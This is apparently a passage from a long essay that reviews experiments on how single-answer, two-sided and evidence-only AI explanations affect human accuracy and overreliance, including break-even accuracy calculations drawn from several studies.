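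The backfire is a reason not to ask readers for a long list of alternatives. It has little bearing on contrastive explanations, where the AI supplies the alternative. Non-experts might even avoid the backfire, since they have good reason to blame their own ignorance if they struggle to list alternatives. But the experiment doesn't clearly support showing alternatives either. Listing two lowered the estimate only from 58% to 54%, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of about 20 students.

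### Support that people can check

None of this shows that giving one answer leads to better decisions. A fluent argument for a false answer can mislead people who see it alone, perhaps more than if they also saw a rival argument. The case for giving a single answer therefore depends on the support provided with that answer.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In one of its examples, an AI labels a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The explanation is plausible, but the highlighted words don't reveal that the label is wrong. Highlighting works much better when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. If the AI answers Ulm and highlights that word in a trusted biography,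 the reader can confirm the answer at a glance.

In both cases the AI highlights words in a text, so the form of the explanation doesn't determine whether it helps. Fok and Weld also think it matters little whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached its answer. A reason the AI made up afterwards is good enough if people can use it to check the answer.

Their clearest example is a maze. An AI says there is a path from the entrance to the exit and draws it. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking that the line doesn't cross a wall takes seconds. Computer scientists study many problems like this, which are hard to solve but easy to check. If the line does cross a wall, though, the person knows only that this path fails, not whether another one exists.

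When a person can easily check an AI's answers, the two together can be more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Suppose the person can always tell whether the AI is right, accepts its right answers, and otherwise works alone. If the AI is right with probability *a* and the person alone with probability *h*, their combined accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*. In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right 10% of the time and the person 80%, and together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%. An AI that is right 80% of the time and a non-expert who is right 55% of the time would reach 91%. This assumes the person does as well as usual on the questions the AI gets wrong, and those may be harder.

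Fok and Weld compared this theory with the results of earlier experiments. Their table has 29 entries, each pairing a task with a type of explanation. In 21 of them, people working with an AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three they did, but they also did without the explanation. In the remaining five, which included maze solving and trivia questions, they outperformed both apparently because of the explanation, which in all five cases let them check the answer. The pattern is striking, but the tasks differed in many other ways, and Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as checkable.

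In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly by changing how much effort checking took. They argue that people weigh the effort of solving a problem or checking the AI's answer against the ease of just accepting it. In some earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people may not have bothered. For example, checking an AI's estimate of the calories in a meal meant estimating the calories in each ingredient and adding them up.

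In five studies with 731 participants in total, people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance on easy mazes, but it did on hard ones, because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when correct answers earned them more money. They valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

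If people do weigh effort in this way, a second option could be harmful. It gives them more to read, and if neither argument is easy to check, they may accept the recommended answer to save effort. This is an inference, because the maze studies did not compare one answer with two. The mazes were also unusually easy to check, since anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall. A patient who reads that a drug suits people with a certain blood result may be unable to judge whether that is true, however short the explanation is.

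Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied a task closer to asking a chatbot a question. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, some of them factual, such as whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants became suspicious when statements in a reply contradicted each other, and they looked for sources to verify details. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult questions with prepared replies from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it had links to sources.

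| Feature of the reply | When the answer was right | When the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | People relied on it more | People relied on it more |
| Links to sources | People relied on it more, though explanations had a larger effect | People relied on it less |

This is good evidence for preferring sources to explanations. Explanations made people more likely to accept whatever Theta answered, while sources helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that contradicted themselves also reduced overreliance, compared with consistent explanations and with no explanation. That finding is less secure because the contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways.

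### Readers who never check

Defenders of contrastive explanations can accept all this and reply that nothing prompts most people who get a single answer to check it. Sources help only people who open them, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study of AI-assisted search in which participants rarely clicked on them. In their own experiment, people who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Good explanations and sources can therefore discourage the inquiry they were meant to help. Participants in an experiment also know that their task is to find the right answer, so they may look harder than someone who reads a chatbot's reply at home.

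A contradiction within a reply can warn the reader that the answer may be wrong, but many wrong answers are consistent. A foil reminds the reader every time that the answer could be different, and it can point to the fact worth checking. The maze studies partly support giving a single answer, because people took more care when more money was at stake. But people can take care only if they suspect that the AI might be wrong, and a non-expert who reads one confident answer may not suspect this.

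For some questions, people can't check the answer without seeing the alternatives. Fok and Weld describe a task of finding which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path from the start. If the AI draws a path to one exit, a person can confirm that the path is open but not that it is the shortest. They predict that people would need to see the best path to each exit, though they did not test this. Natalie's question is similar, because even well-sourced evidence about pilates alone can't show that it suits her better than resistance training.

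## The case for giving evidence without a recommendation

An AI can show people the alternatives without telling them which one it ranks first. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes this approach and calls it evaluative AI. The person names the answers they are considering, the system gives evidence for and against each one, and the person decides. Miller argues that people who receive a recommendation tend either to dismiss it or to fixate on it, and often don't study the explanation closely enough to correct either mistake. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) adopts his view and recommends that reasoning tools stop before giving a conclusion.

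Miller's criticism also applies to contrastive explanations. He regards them as persuasion because they give evidence for the recommended answer and against the foil, but not the reverse. If Natalie asked an evaluative system about resistance training, she would get the best reasons for choosing it and the reasons against it. She could also decide which options to examine, which a two-sided explanation would not let her do.

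Miller compares the two kinds of adviser to two friends. Bluster always tells you which answer is best and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and points out the strengths and weaknesses of your idea. In a survey during one of Miller's talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The respondents had no decision to make at the time, though, and Miller expects that people using such systems will often choose the one that gives them less work.

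He also cites a study by Rudolph of trainee anaesthetists dealing with a crisis. Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept every possibility open did little better. The best trainees jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Evaluative AI should help people do this, but it helps most if their early conclusion is reasonable, and trainee anaesthetists have medical training to draw on.

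### A diagnosis, step by step

Miller sketches a system for a doctor examining a mark on a patient's skin. The doctor enters a photograph and some details, such as where the mark is. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, including melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, without ranking them. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system lists the evidence for it (the mark is on the back, has a typical colour, shows scarring and sometimes bleeds) and against it (the mark is asymmetric, itches and has recently changed colour). The doctor can do the same for melanoma, and then makes the diagnosis, also drawing on any information the system doesn't have. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for images of skin cancer.

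To list the evidence, the system has to measure how strongly each finding supports a diagnosis. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used the weight of evidence, which Alvarez Melis and colleagues had adapted from the work of the statistician I. J. Good. For a finding *e* and a hypothesis *h*, it is

log [P(*e* | *h*) ÷ P(*e* | not *h*)]

P(*e* | *h*) is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, and P(*e* | not *h*) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither.

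Suppose the doctor has narrowed the diagnosis to basal cell carcinoma or melanoma. These made-up figures use natural logarithms.

| Finding | Probability if carcinoma | Probability if melanoma | Ratio | Weight for carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes bleeds | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.10 |
| Scarring | 40% | 20% | 2 | +0.69 |
| Asymmetric shape | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The weights add up to 0.41, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. If the two diagnoses were equally likely at the start, carcinoma is now 1.5 times as likely as melanoma, a probability of 60%. Two findings favour carcinoma and only the asymmetry favours melanoma, but the case is close because the asymmetry has a larger weight than either of the other two.

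The total doesn't account for how common each disease is. If melanoma was twice as likely as carcinoma before the doctor looked at the findings, the odds for carcinoma are 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75 to 1. Carcinoma's probability is 43%, so melanoma is the more likely diagnosis even though the weights favour carcinoma. Adding the weights also assumes that the findings are independent once the diagnosis is fixed. If marks that bleed usually scar as well, the sum partly counts the same evidence twice. Le and colleagues suggest that people can adjust the weights themselves. For example, a doctor might give no weight to dense hair in the photograph, even if the model gives it a large one.

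### Evidence for every option

Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 non-experts, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weights for that prediction. A second group saw the same weights but wasn't told the prediction or which price the weights referred to. The third group saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

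| Measure | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People with evidence for all three prices made the best judgments and took no longer. They liked their system about as much as people who saw predictions liked theirs. The group whose prediction was hidden gave the worst ratings. In a follow-up with 95 people, many of those with a hidden prediction ignored the weights because they couldn't tell which price the weights supported.

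However, testing with an AI that is wrong half the time makes its recommendations look unusually harmful. Compared with showing the AI's prediction, showing evidence for all three prices reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by about 7. If people responded the same way to a better AI, and everyone who stopped accepting a wrong answer switched to the right one, the two approaches would produce equally many correct decisions when the AI was about 76% accurate. Above that, showing the prediction would work better. With three prices to choose from, some of those people would have switched to another wrong answer, so the true break-even accuracy is probably lower.

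An experiment that varied the AI's accuracy fits this estimate. In *Beyond Recommender*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had 140 people sort short news items into business, entertainment or politics, a task people got right about 80% of the time on their own. When the AI was right 90% of the time, people were more accurate with its recommendation than with evidence for and against each category. When it was right 65% of the time, the evidence reduced overreliance, and people were keener to keep using the system that gave it. People also tended to be more accurate with the evidence, but that difference could have been due to chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that an AI could recommend an answer when it is confident and offer only evidence when it is not.

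*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) came closer to Miller's design by letting people choose which evidence to open. Its 375 participants in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated how likely each was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
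|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only, which people had to open | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could be due to chance, but the three groups with evidence were clearly slower than the other two. Only 63% of the people who had to open the evidence looked at both sides every time. The AI's own Brier score was 0.178, not much better than that of people working alone, so no way of presenting its advice could have helped much. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the idea that people will engage with evidence because they control it.

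### Learning, and deciding first

Withholding the recommendation may also help people answer better on their own later, because they have to work out the answer themselves. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this by asking people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions, one before the AI helped, one with its help and one afterwards. In the version without a recommendation, people read only a relevant fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and had to decide which meal contained more.

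The figures below come from three experiments with 221 to 268 people each. They show roughly how much of the possible improvement people achieved, where 1 means they went on to answer everything correctly. The last column covers questions that the same people answered without AI, after which they learned only whether they were right.

| Help from the AI | Improvement with the AI | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards without AI help |
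|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation after people had decided | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help led to better choices at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught people more than they learned without the AI. A replication gave the same result. People who enjoy mental effort learned more from these explanations than people who don't.

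This is good evidence about learning, at least over a few minutes. It doesn't show whether people would notice a mistake, because the simulated AI was always right. The facts were also easy to use. Someone who knows that avocado is fatty and sees it in one of the meals has almost been told the answer, whereas people in the housing experiment had to guess what the weights referred to. This probably explains why explanations alone worked so much better here.

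Another way to make people think is to have them decide before they see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with two other designs, one that made people wait 30 seconds for the advice and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers compared the combined results for the three designs with those for people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately.

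| Choosing the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Overreliance | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately, but about 67% of the time with the three designs. This loss cancelled most of the gain on questions where the AI was wrong. People also found the three designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

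Miller describes this kind of design as Bluster pausing before giving an opinion. The person still gets one recommendation and no help assessing the other options. That may be why people who decided first in the nutrition experiment learned nothing extra. Gajos and Mamykina suggest these participants may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without combining its explanation with what they knew.

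### Tests with language models

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the approach with prepared outputs from the language model GPT-4. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme connected some of them. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who could explore evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people who received one. They also took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9.

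Benk and Miller argue that people made different kinds of mistakes even though accuracy was equal. Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said a theme was present, and people who knew more about the task were just as affected. Evidence without a recommendation had no detectable effect on this threshold. A forensic analyst with a lower threshold would accuse more innocent people, even if the analyst made just as many correct decisions. But a lower threshold isn't always worse. People without an AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present, so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral.

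In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. Some had the full document, some had only passages that a search tool picked out, and some had a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages did about as well as people with the full document, and worked faster. People with the explanations also worked quickly, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate. This supports giving people raw evidence instead of another AI judgment, although everyone in the experiment already had an answer to check.

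Doctors' results with language models show how much accuracy people could lose if the AI withheld its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they saw a language model's answers. On questions they had got wrong alone, they adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time. When a doctor judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. So evidence can mislead even experts into accepting wrong answers. The physicians did not try seeing the evidence without an answer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement they would have kept.

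### When people can't name or weigh the options

Natalie might never think of pilates. If she asks an evaluative system only about running and resistance training, it could give her accurate evidence about two exercises that suit her less well. Even if she does think of pilates, she may not know how to weigh flexibility against muscle. Patients often can't name a few plausible diagnoses, as doctors usually can.

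Feedback on people's own ideas can leave them short of new ones. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had 21 people choose investment funds with two language-model assistants. One recommended funds, and the other commented on a plan that the person had written. People spent about 17 minutes with the second assistant and 9 with the first, and they were almost evenly split over which they preferred. About two-thirds said that the recommendations gave them new insights, compared with about half for the comments. One person admitted to looking for sentences that confirmed their strategy. The task had no single right answer, so the experiment can't show which assistant led to more correct decisions.

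Miller replies that the system doesn't have to wait for the person to think of every option. It can offer a shortlist, as in the skin example, or let the person choose first and point to other options if it strongly disagrees. He also limits the proposal to fairly important decisions that come up rarely, where the person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) presents evaluative AI as a better fit for experts in fields such as medicine and law. Miller accepts that evaluative AI will take more effort, and thinks better decisions may require that effort.

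A shortlist helps people who can't name the options, but it also brings back some of the AI's influence. If the right answer is missing from the list, a non-expert is unlikely to add it. A shortlist also doesn't help people weigh the evidence. For one house in the follow-up to the housing experiment, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high. Withholding the AI's prediction didn't protect them, because the evidence came from the same faulty model.

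Experts can sometimes catch such an error because they have information the model lacks. A doctor who has examined the patient, for example, can discount a misleading finding. A non-expert often has only the system's weights and can at best repeat the AI's calculation. People in the housing experiment did notice when two prices had similarly strong evidence, so they could tell that the answer was uncertain. But an AI could also convey this uncertainty by recommending an answer with a stated level of uncertainty, and Le and colleagues did not compare their design with that.

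## Arguments for and against a claim: the gain when the AI is wrong and the loss when it is right

Seeing arguments against the AI's answer should help people reject some of its wrong answers, but it should also lead them to reject some of its correct ones. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured both effects in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers. One group got a single answer with reasons, another got arguments for two opposite answers, and a third got evidence without a recommendation. Si and colleagues call the paired arguments a contrastive explanation, but the arguments were two-sided, since they came with no verdict.

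### Five groups, one set of claims

Participants judged whether claims from FoolMeTwice were true or false. Crowdworkers wrote the claims in this collection from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Si and colleagues selected 200 claims, half of them true, that each took at least two sentences of Wikipedia to check. Each person judged 20, and the instructions discouraged searching the web.

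Each of the five groups had 16 people. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs a search tool could find. A third read a short explanation in which ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, called the claim true or false and gave its reasons. The two-sided group read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation. ChatGPT wrote all its explanations from the same ten paragraphs, and its single answers were right on 78% of the claims. Without the paragraphs, it would have been right on only 59.5%.

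In the results below, "AI right" means that ChatGPT's single answer to a claim was correct, including for groups that never saw that answer.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Single-answer explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and single-answer explanation | 87% | 43% |

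Each claim had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a claim wrong when ChatGPT was wrong had agreed with it. This overreliance was 65% with the single-answer explanation, and people would have done better on those claims with no help. Many of them wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. The two-sided explanation raised accuracy on these claims by 21 percentage points but lowered it by 14 points on the claims ChatGPT got right. Both differences were statistically significant.

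The passages helped people avoid the AI's mistakes about as well as the two-sided explanation did, and people who read them were less likely to reject the AI's answer when it was right. But they took 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1.0 minute with the single-answer explanation. Adding that explanation to the passages didn't save any time (2.7 minutes). People who read only the single-answer explanation spent about as long on claims where it was wrong as on claims where it was right, so its mistakes don't seem to have made them more careful.

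Overall, people were almost equally accurate with the single-answer explanation (74%) and with the passages (73%), and much less accurate with no help (59%).

Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment, which Si and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who had some help, average confidence was above 0.6 on both correct and wrong judgments. Those who read only ChatGPT's explanations, whether single or two-sided, were less confident than those who had passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong. There is no sign that seeing both sides helped people recognise their own mistakes.

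### How readers chose a side

Si and colleagues also asked people to explain their judgments. In the two-sided group, 41.8% of the explanations were based on which argument seemed stronger. This approach works only if the right answer usually gets the better argument. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third when arguing for the claim and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader who didn't already know the answer and couldn't see the article had little basis for choosing between the two arguments, and some chose the wrong side.

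In another 26.9% of cases, both arguments pointed to the same answer. For example, a false claim about *Citizen Kane* mentioned "the only verified original sled prop", but the argument meant to support it acknowledged that there was more than one sled, and readers noticed. Sometimes ChatGPT declared a claim true when asked to argue that it was false. These judgments therefore relied on the model's failure to argue the side it was given. A model that argues better for false answers would give readers fewer of these clues, so two-sided explanations might protect them less than they did in 2023.

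Readers of the single-answer explanation relied on similar slips. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, the most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. This fits what Kim and colleagues later found, that contradictions in an explanation reduce overreliance. When people rejected a right answer, they most often relied on their own knowledge or guessed (46.4%). One person remembered a tour of Alcatraz and wrongly accepted a claim about a music room there.

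People who had both the passages and the single explanation mostly used the passages to overrule a wrong answer (63.5%). But the passages contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. When the search missed some of that evidence, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people's accuracy fell too.

### The break-even accuracy

Whether the 21 points gained are worth the 14 points lost depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *a* is the share of questions the AI gets right, people's expected accuracy is

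- *a* × 0.87 + (1 − *a*) × 0.35 with the single-answer explanation
- *a* × 0.73 + (1 − *a*) × 0.56 with the two-sided explanation

The two are equal when the correct decisions lost match the correct decisions gained, that is, when *a* × 0.14 = (1 − *a*) × 0.21. More generally, if *G* is the gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong and *L* is the loss when it is right, then *a* × *L* = (1 − *a*) × *G*, and the break-even accuracy is

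*a* = *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The two-sided explanation breaks even with the single-answer explanation when the AI's accuracy is 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.14), or 60%. For the passages, the gain over the single-answer explanation is 0.19 and the loss is 0.08, so they break even at 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.08), or about 70%. People decide better with the single-answer explanation only when the AI's accuracy is above these figures.

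The next table applies the same formulas to AIs of different accuracy. The last row shows what people would achieve if they accepted every answer without reading it.

| What people see | AI right 60% of the time | 78% | 90% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer explanation | 66.2% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 85.4% |
| Two-sided explanation | 66.2% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 69.0% | 73.5% | 76.5% | 78.3% |
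| The AI's answer, always accepted | 60.0% | 78.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |

As the AI improves, the two-sided explanation falls further behind. An AI that is right 97% of the time makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 questions. The two-sided explanation would correct about 6 of those decisions and make about 136 others wrong. The last row also weakens the case for explanations in general, because once the AI is right more than about 73% of the time, people in this experiment would have scored higher by accepting all its answers than by reading any of the three kinds of help and deciding for themselves.

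On many ordinary questions, AI accuracy is now well above the break-even figures. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots for two weeks on factual questions about each day's news. The chatbots got 88.1% of the 12,600 answers right, and the best were right about 95% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash made a mistake on about one question in 22, and GPT-5 on about one in seven. The test conditions were favourable, and accuracy is lower on harder questions. But if people responded as they did in Si and colleagues' experiment, routinely giving them arguments for both answers to a news question would lead them to make more mistakes.

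The formula treats every wrong decision as equally bad, which isn't always reasonable. Someone who asks whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat risks their life if they accept a wrong "yes", but loses only a meal if they reject a right one. If accepting bad advice is *c* times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the gain counts *c* times as much and the break-even accuracy becomes *cG* ÷ (*cG* + *L*). If the AI is right 90% of the time, the two-sided explanation is worth showing when accepting bad advice does more than 6 times the harm. At 97% accuracy, the threshold rises to about 22 times. The mushroom question would meet these thresholds, but most questions people ask a chatbot would not.

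### How much weight the figures can bear

With 16 people in each group, the gain and the loss are both uncertain. A rough calculation that accounts for differences between participants puts the break-even accuracy of the two-sided explanation between about 35% and 80%. That whole range is below the average accuracy of the chatbots in the news test. The break-even accuracy for the passages is even less certain, because their 8-point loss could be due to chance. If it is, the passages might be better than the single-answer explanation however accurate the AI is.

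The table's figures also depend on people responding to a 97%-accurate AI as they did to a 78%-accurate one, which they probably wouldn't. The news study notes that a system that is right 95% of the time invites more reliance than one that is right 70% of the time. People who learn that an AI is nearly always right can accept its answers more readily, which would bring their own accuracy closer to 97%. Readers of a two-sided explanation can't do this because they don't know which answer the AI chose. The gap at high accuracy could therefore be larger than the 13 points in the table. The same trust would also make people less likely to catch the AI's rare mistakes.

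An AI's average accuracy can also hide questions on which it is much weaker. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking assistant, described in *Human-AI Complementarity*, that judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly but only 60.5% of the 280 on which it was least confident. Showing the other side might be a reasonable choice for those 280 sentences, even if it might be a mistake for the full set.

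### Removing the verdict or adding an argument

Unlike the single-answer group, the two-sided group in Si and colleagues' experiment read an argument against ChatGPT's answer and didn't know which answer was ChatGPT's. Either difference could have reduced overreliance, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Results from the other groups suggest that much of the gain came from removing the verdict. People who saw only the claims got 49% right when the AI was wrong, so hiding ChatGPT's output would have achieved 14 of the 21 points gained. But it would also have lowered accuracy by 26 points when the AI was right, instead of 14. People who read the passages, which came with no verdict and no argument written for either side, did almost as well as the two-sided group when the AI was wrong. This comparison is only indirect, because the passages also contain information that ChatGPT's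 arguments leave out. A clean test would need a group that saw the AI's verdict together with both arguments. We would also learn more from that test about contrastive explanations, since they keep the verdict.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a similar test in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. For each problem, participants saw an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and judged whether it was correct. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each group had 25 people, and the groups differed in what they saw alongside the answer.

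| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Adding reasons against the AI's answer to the reasons for it cut acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and of right answers by 6.3. The break-even accuracy is therefore about 64% (11.1 ÷ 17.4). This is close to the 60% from 2023, although the models were newer, the questions were different and people could see the AI's answer throughout. An opposing argument may therefore have some effect even when the AI's answer stays visible. But each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so both differences could easily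 be due to chance.

In Palod and colleagues' results, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the two-sided version than with the bare answer. The same was true, to a lesser extent, of the summary of the model's reasoning, although they describe only the two-sided version as achieving both. The effect also depended on what people knew. Among those who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 56.7% with reasons on both sides and 51.2% with only the supporting ones. Among those who said they knew the answer at once, it was 61.5% with both sides and 76.9% with only the supporting reasons. These subgroups were small, but the pattern suggests that a case against an answer is more likely to reduce accuracy among people who can already judge it.

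One of their examples shows how this loss can happen. The AI had correctly solved an integral, and a second model then had to give reasons why the answer might be wrong. It mostly listed errors that someone could make but the AI had not, such as treating an even function as odd or forgetting a factor of one half. A mathematician would see this quickly, but a non-expert might take the list as evidence of a problem.

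In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that reading arguments for both answers helped people when the AI was wrong, without clearly hurting them when it was right. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a language model freely and press a button to ask for its answer. Half first read a model's arguments for both possible answers. The AI's usual answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

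People who read the arguments moved less towards the AI's answer. They were more accurate when the AI was wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss when it was right. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance, and neither group beat the AI's 75%. The arguments also made calibration worse, with Brier scores about 14% higher. Recchia and colleagues think this happened because the group without them deferred more confidently to an AI that was usually right.

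The protection in this experiment is hard to interpret. The researchers had not planned the analysis that revealed it, and each person faced only one question on which the AI's usual answer was wrong. The researchers examined the 72 conversations after which people had answered such a question correctly. In 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. In about 40, people had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on asking follow-up questions, which readers of a fixed explanation can't do.

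Seeing a second answer may not be enough to help people when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI's top two answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Compared with working alone, seeing both answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

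### A larger test with evidence from the web

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison of two-sided advice and plain evidence. People checked sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini. An AI assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each factual claim and gave a verdict. The researchers divided people into ten groups of about 72 and showed each group different parts of the assistant's output. The two-sided group saw two complete outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The results below are for the 280 low-confidence sentences.

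| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No detectable change from no help | No detectable change from no help |
| One output with a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (implied by the other figures) |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |

People shown two opposing outputs were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people shown one. Based on Si and colleagues' result, the two groups should have nearly tied, because the AI was right 60.5% of the time. People shown two outputs relied less on the AI's mistakes, but they also gained nothing from its correct answers. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the two outputs, which together were twice as long as anything the other groups read. Jain and colleagues also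 hadn't trained the assistant to argue for both sides. The result is a reason for caution about long paired arguments, but shorter or better ones might help more.

The evidence did better than the two opposing outputs and was the only kind of help that significantly improved on no help. Compared with one complete output, it raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 7 when the AI was right. That gives a break-even accuracy of about 74%, close to the 70% for the passages in Si and colleagues' experiment. The evidence's lead over the single output in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but in two experiments with different models and sources, evidence reduced accuracy less than opposing arguments did when the AI was right.

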